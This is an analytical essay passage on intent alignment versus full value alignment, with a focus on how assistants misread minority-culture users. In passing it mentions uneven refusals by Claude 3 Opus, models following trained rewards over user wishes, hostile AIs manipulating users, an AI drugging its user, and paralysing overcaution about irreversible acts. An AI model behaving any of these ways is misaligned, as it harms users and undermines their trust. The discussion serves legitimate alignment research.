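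The severity of a harm alone is a poor guide to the motive behind it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors on two Boeing 737 MAX planes fed false readings into software meant to stop the nose from rising too far. The software pushed the nose down, as it would have if the readings had been true, and more than 300 people died. The software had no motives, and the number of deaths is no evidence that its goal differed from its designers'.

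A more informative test is what an AI would do if someone pointed out the error. An AI that is trying to please its operator will switch to oranges once it learns that the operator prefers them. By this test, many cultural misreadings are honest mistakes, since the models that Arif and colleagues tested nearly always followed a custom when the prompt stated both the custom and the country. Models mostly ignored stated norms on the health questions from Varadarajan and colleagues, and those failures are harder to classify.

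The test also suggests why severity seemed to matter to Dai. Some errors are so destructive that nobody can point them out at all, or not until it is too late, and then an AI's willingness to accept correction helps little. But that is a reason to worry about irreversible mistakes whether or not we call them misalignment.

Some of the worse service that minority-culture users get may count as misalignment even on Christiano's definition. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer some users' questions but answered the same questions for others, which is hard to describe as trying its best for everyone. A model that recognizes that a request is ambiguous but answers without asking what the user meant may be doing what its training rewarded instead of what the user wants. Both cases are judgment calls because, as Christiano concedes, it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI.

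However, the model already had the information it needed in these cases, so more value knowledge wouldn't fix the failures. When knowledge is missing, as with an assistant that has never encountered taarof, there is usually no sign of a bad motive. Premise 5 requires cases in which missing value knowledge is itself a failure to try, and the experiments don't provide any.

### Whether one person has a single intent

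In *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), Joe Rogero makes a more basic objection, that people don't have a coherent intent for an AI to follow. Every instruction is ambiguous. An AI can resolve the ambiguity itself or ask, but the answer will contain new ambiguities, and at some point it has to stop asking and act. It also has to balance conflicting instructions and refuse requests whose consequences would horrify the person who made them.

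In Rogero's view, an AI that did all this well would effectively be working out its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that did less would at some point go against what its developers want, so intent alignment would either turn into a kind of value alignment or fail.

Herd agreed that long-term intent alignment is close to incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions. But he argued that following instructions as the person meant them at the time is coherent. Rogero doubted that this solves the problem. For example, if a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that delivers instructions, the AI has to know a good deal about its real developers to notice.

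Rogero is right that wants conflict. Someone who is trying to quit smoking and asks an assistant to order cigarettes wants both things, and observing them longer won't show which want is the real one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that people's intentions may still be ambiguous once the AI is in use. Minority-culture users may face such conflicts often. A woman who grew up in a Nepali family in London might want to sound direct to her manager and deferential to her uncle, and be unsure which tone to use with an uncle who is also her manager. Assuming she has typical Nepali or British preferences would not resolve that uncertainty.

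But an assistant doesn't need to understand this woman completely to write a useful draft. Human assistants regularly work for people who want incompatible things, and they manage by asking questions and showing their work. Shah suggests a similar approach for AI. If a person's answers depend on the order of the questions, the AI can ask how they would like to be asked, and if that doesn't help, it can choose at random among the options or take an average. This is fine for an email, but it would be alarming for a decision about the future of humanity, which is closer to what Rogero has in mind.

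The charge also gives little support to premise 5. If one person's wants are incoherent, the values of eight billion people are presumably at least as hard to reconcile. Rogero, however, raises the possibility that extrapolating one person's wishes might be harder than extrapolating everyone's, because the AI would also have to pick out that particular mind. For an assistant that replies to whoever is logged in, identifying the right person is mostly a security problem.

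### How much the AI has to know

The case for broad value knowledge doesn't have to rest on the definition of alignment. In a 2021 forum post, Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour, argued that a powerful AI can't be safe without human values. The argument has four steps:

1. A powerful AI will affect the world, even if its task is only to copy a strawberry.
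2. We want it to avoid effects that are large or dangerous.
3. Only human values determine which effects count as large or dangerous.
4. The AI therefore needs a good understanding of human values to do even a limited task safely.

For the third step, Armstrong imagines an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so change the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass, killing every human would be a trivial effect next to that. The AI could not infer from physics that we care enormously about the deaths and hardly at all about the orbits. Armstrong concludes that an AI able to judge which side effects are acceptable would already have nearly all of the human preferences needed to define full alignment.

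Shah accepted that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, but considered this a weak conclusion. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than Shah had. Shah rejected the further inference that a safe AI must contain all of it. A well-motivated personal assistant needs to know a fair amount about what people care about, but not how to settle exotic philosophical cases. When a choice is important and unclear, the assistant explains the options and asks the user.

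Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, distinguished between teaching an AI norms and making it want to follow them. Suppose an AI learns from online videos what people widely regard as acceptable, and its designers then make it want to stay within those limits. More complicated norms would require more videos, but giving the AI that motive would be no harder, because the designers only have to make it want to follow whatever norms it has learned. They would have to do much more work on the AI's motives to capture everything about one person's preferences.

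If Byrnes is right, the need for cultural knowledge mainly gives an AI more to learn. Learning about minority cultures may be hard, since there are fewer videos to learn from, and an AI might mistake the customs in the available videos for everyone's. But the designers wouldn't have to solve the problem of motivation again for each community. Premise 5 requires the learning to be so demanding that it outweighs everything else, and Byrnes's view gives no reason to expect that.

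Alex Turner, who studied how to limit AI side effects, questioned whether what counts as a "large" effect depends on human values at all. His method penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, and he reported that the penalty worked even when those goals were random or very simple. An AI that avoids gaining or destroying options may therefore avoid much of what people dislike without being given a description of their values. Turner also suspected, with low confidence, that an AI with large effects would need either more assumptions about values or a ready-made description of the world. His method helps more with limited tasks than with ambitious ones.

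An AI that knows only a few human values can be dangerous if it optimizes hard for them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies three mathematical models in which people use an incomplete encoding of their values to select an AI, and derives the conditions under which they still select one with catastrophic values. This supports Armstrong, but mainly as an objection to giving an AI a simplified set of values and letting it optimize the world. It applies less to Shah's assistant, which hands uncertain decisions back to a person.

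*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) favours a short list of aims, centred on accepting correction and shutdown. It relies on an earlier proof that alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. If that result carries over to real systems, full value alignment would be harder than a narrower target for a reason unrelated to culture. But the paper also proves that accepting correction and doing people good are logically independent, so an assistant that accepts every correction could still serve a Nepali shopkeeper badly until someone corrects it.

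### Wei Dai's counterexamples

Shah claimed that when a very capable AI fails because it doesn't know all of human values, the situation is unlikely to arise, or the AI can avoid it by deferring to a person, or it doesn't matter very much. Dai answered with five cases, including these:

- A friend sends the user a new moral argument, and the user's AI can't tell whether a hostile AI wrote it to manipulate the user.
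- The user asks for help becoming more faithful to a religion or cause.
- Many AIs merge by combining their owners' goals, and anyone who can't state theirs precisely gets left behind.
- Someone threatens to create vast numbers of suffering simulated minds unless the user hands over most of their resources.

Shah replied that most of these aren't failures to know what the user wants. Nobody wants the threat carried out, and the difficulty is deciding how to respond. Shah had in mind cases like an AI that injects its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more. But Dai pointed out that people who don't know exactly what they care about are easier to threaten. For example, someone sure that happy lives can make up for suffering could ignore some threats that would frighten someone who was unsure. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help here in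 a way that intent alignment doesn't.

They also disagreed about how much these problems matter, though neither had much evidence for a number. Shah very roughly estimated that alignment failures were about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to pose an existential risk, while Dai estimated one to five times as likely.

Dai's cases show that intent alignment leaves serious problems unsolved, but not that it is as hard as full value alignment. In several of them, the users themselves lack the missing knowledge, so an assistant couldn't get it by learning about their community. The request for religious faith is the closest to ordinary service. Shah would have the AI help, perhaps after a warning, but Dai worried that this assumes people can't be wrong about morality. A fully value-aligned AI would have to answer the harder question of whether greater faith is good for this person, whereas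 an intent-aligned one mostly needs the cultural knowledge to understand what faithfulness means in the user's religion.

### Errors the user can see and errors nobody sees

Shah's defence of partial knowledge depends on someone being able to correct the AI. How well this works for minority-culture users depends on whether they notice the misreading in time. The expected cost of a request can be written as:

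expected cost = p × [d × c + (1 − d) × h]

Here p is the chance of a misreading, d is the chance that the user catches it, c is the effort of fixing it, and h is the harm if nobody catches it. In the dinner example, p is 65% with the default prior and 35% with a prior that fits the community. Suppose c is 1 for editing a draft and h is 100 for offending the colleague.

| Chance that the user catches the error | Default prior | Prior that fits the community |
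|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.1 | 28.1 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 2.1 |

With these made-up numbers, making errors visible reduces the harm by 93%, while the better prior reduces it by 46%. A rule such as "show the user every message before sending it" would help more here than knowledge of the community, and it requires no cultural knowledge.

Visibility doesn't make the service equal, though. If the default prior is wrong for only 8% of other users, people in this community bear about eight times the burden at either level of visibility. Only better knowledge of the community or the individual user would change that ratio.

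Some misreadings are also hard for users to notice. If the assistant translates the refusal into German for a colleague in Berlin, a user who doesn't read German can't judge its tone. An offended colleague may stop sending invitations without explaining why. Someone who gets medical advice that ignores how their family makes decisions may not realize that better advice was possible.

Users can also adapt to an error until they stop noticing it. Indian participants who wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions wrote more like Americans, and people who use such suggestions for years may come to prefer writing that way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which AI systems change the preferences people use to evaluate them. If users are satisfied because their preferences have changed, surveying them wouldn't detect the original misreading.

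An assistant could take extra care with decisions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Christiano thinks such decisions are usually easy to recognize, because it takes little sophistication to see that a binding agreement is a big deal, even if judging the agreement takes a lot. Sending money and deleting files are similarly easy to recognize. But what counts as irreversible sometimes depends on the culture. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, people avoid showing images of someone who has recently died. An assistant that didn't know this might think posting a family photograph is harmless because it can be taken down, but removing it later wouldn't undo the distress.

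Dai saw a related problem with telling an AI to avoid irreversible actions. The rule works if the AI is only slightly unsure what matters to people, but if it is very unsure, almost any action might be a disaster, so it can't act at all. An assistant aware that it knew little about a community might therefore pester its members with questions about every photograph. Shah advises making a best guess in urgent cases, but that guess will come from the default prior.

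So deferring can't fully replace cultural knowledge, because the assistant needs a limited amount of it to recognize when to defer. It has to know that photographs of the dead are a sensitive matter in this community, but not whether the family would agree to this particular picture, because it can ask them.

### Whose intent matters

An AI system can be intent-aligned with its user or with its operator, such as the company that deploys an assistant. The operators of the most powerful AI systems mostly come from well-documented cultures. If the main concern is whether such a system does what its operators want, its misreadings of users such as Nepali shopkeepers may be irrelevant.

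Some evidence suggests that models have good priors for such operators. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview. They compared the answers with average ratings from 555 American participants. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than all of the participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

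The comparison favors the models, because they were predicting an average while each participant gave a single opinion. Strimling and colleagues reply that such an opinion is itself an estimate of a shared standard. The models also made some strange mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of about 3 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but people gave it nearly 8. Knowing what Americans in general approve of also isn't the same as knowing what one American executive wants. Still, these results are much better than those the same research group found across 90 societies, where models captured the differences only weakly.

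The argument is much weaker for American operators. A defender can say that reading their intent also depends on broad knowledge, but a model learns that knowledge from ordinary training text without extra effort.

The case for broad value knowledge is stronger when the operator's instructions affect other people. Suppose an American company tells an AI agent to adapt an advertising campaign for Algeria and Saudi Arabia without offending anyone. To do what the company wants, the agent has to know what offends people in each country. Eriksson and colleagues tested four models, and none reproduced the measured difference in everyday norms between these two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The company would be unlikely to notice such a mistake, because it presumably knows less about Algeria than the agent does.

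The models' default is also likely to suit the company better than its customers. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and the fourth model's were second closest to its U.S. ratings. These default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they reflect the models' picture of America. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, though most of that pattern disappeared after the researchers controlled for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

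A company with customers everywhere would need an agent that knows something about nearly every community, which is close to broad value knowledge. But the agent would only have to predict how people will react. If an advertisement would please one community and offend another, the agent can report the conflict and let the company decide, whereas a fully value-aligned AI would have to get the decision right.

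An agent that runs an offensive campaign is still fully intent-aligned if its operator doesn't care whom the campaign offends. Agents that serve different people can also each be intent-aligned while working against one another. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment generally doesn't carry over from individual systems to a society, because well-aligned agents can still produce harmful results together. People whose interests no operator represents are the most exposed to this harm, and inferring the operators' intent more accurately would not protect them.
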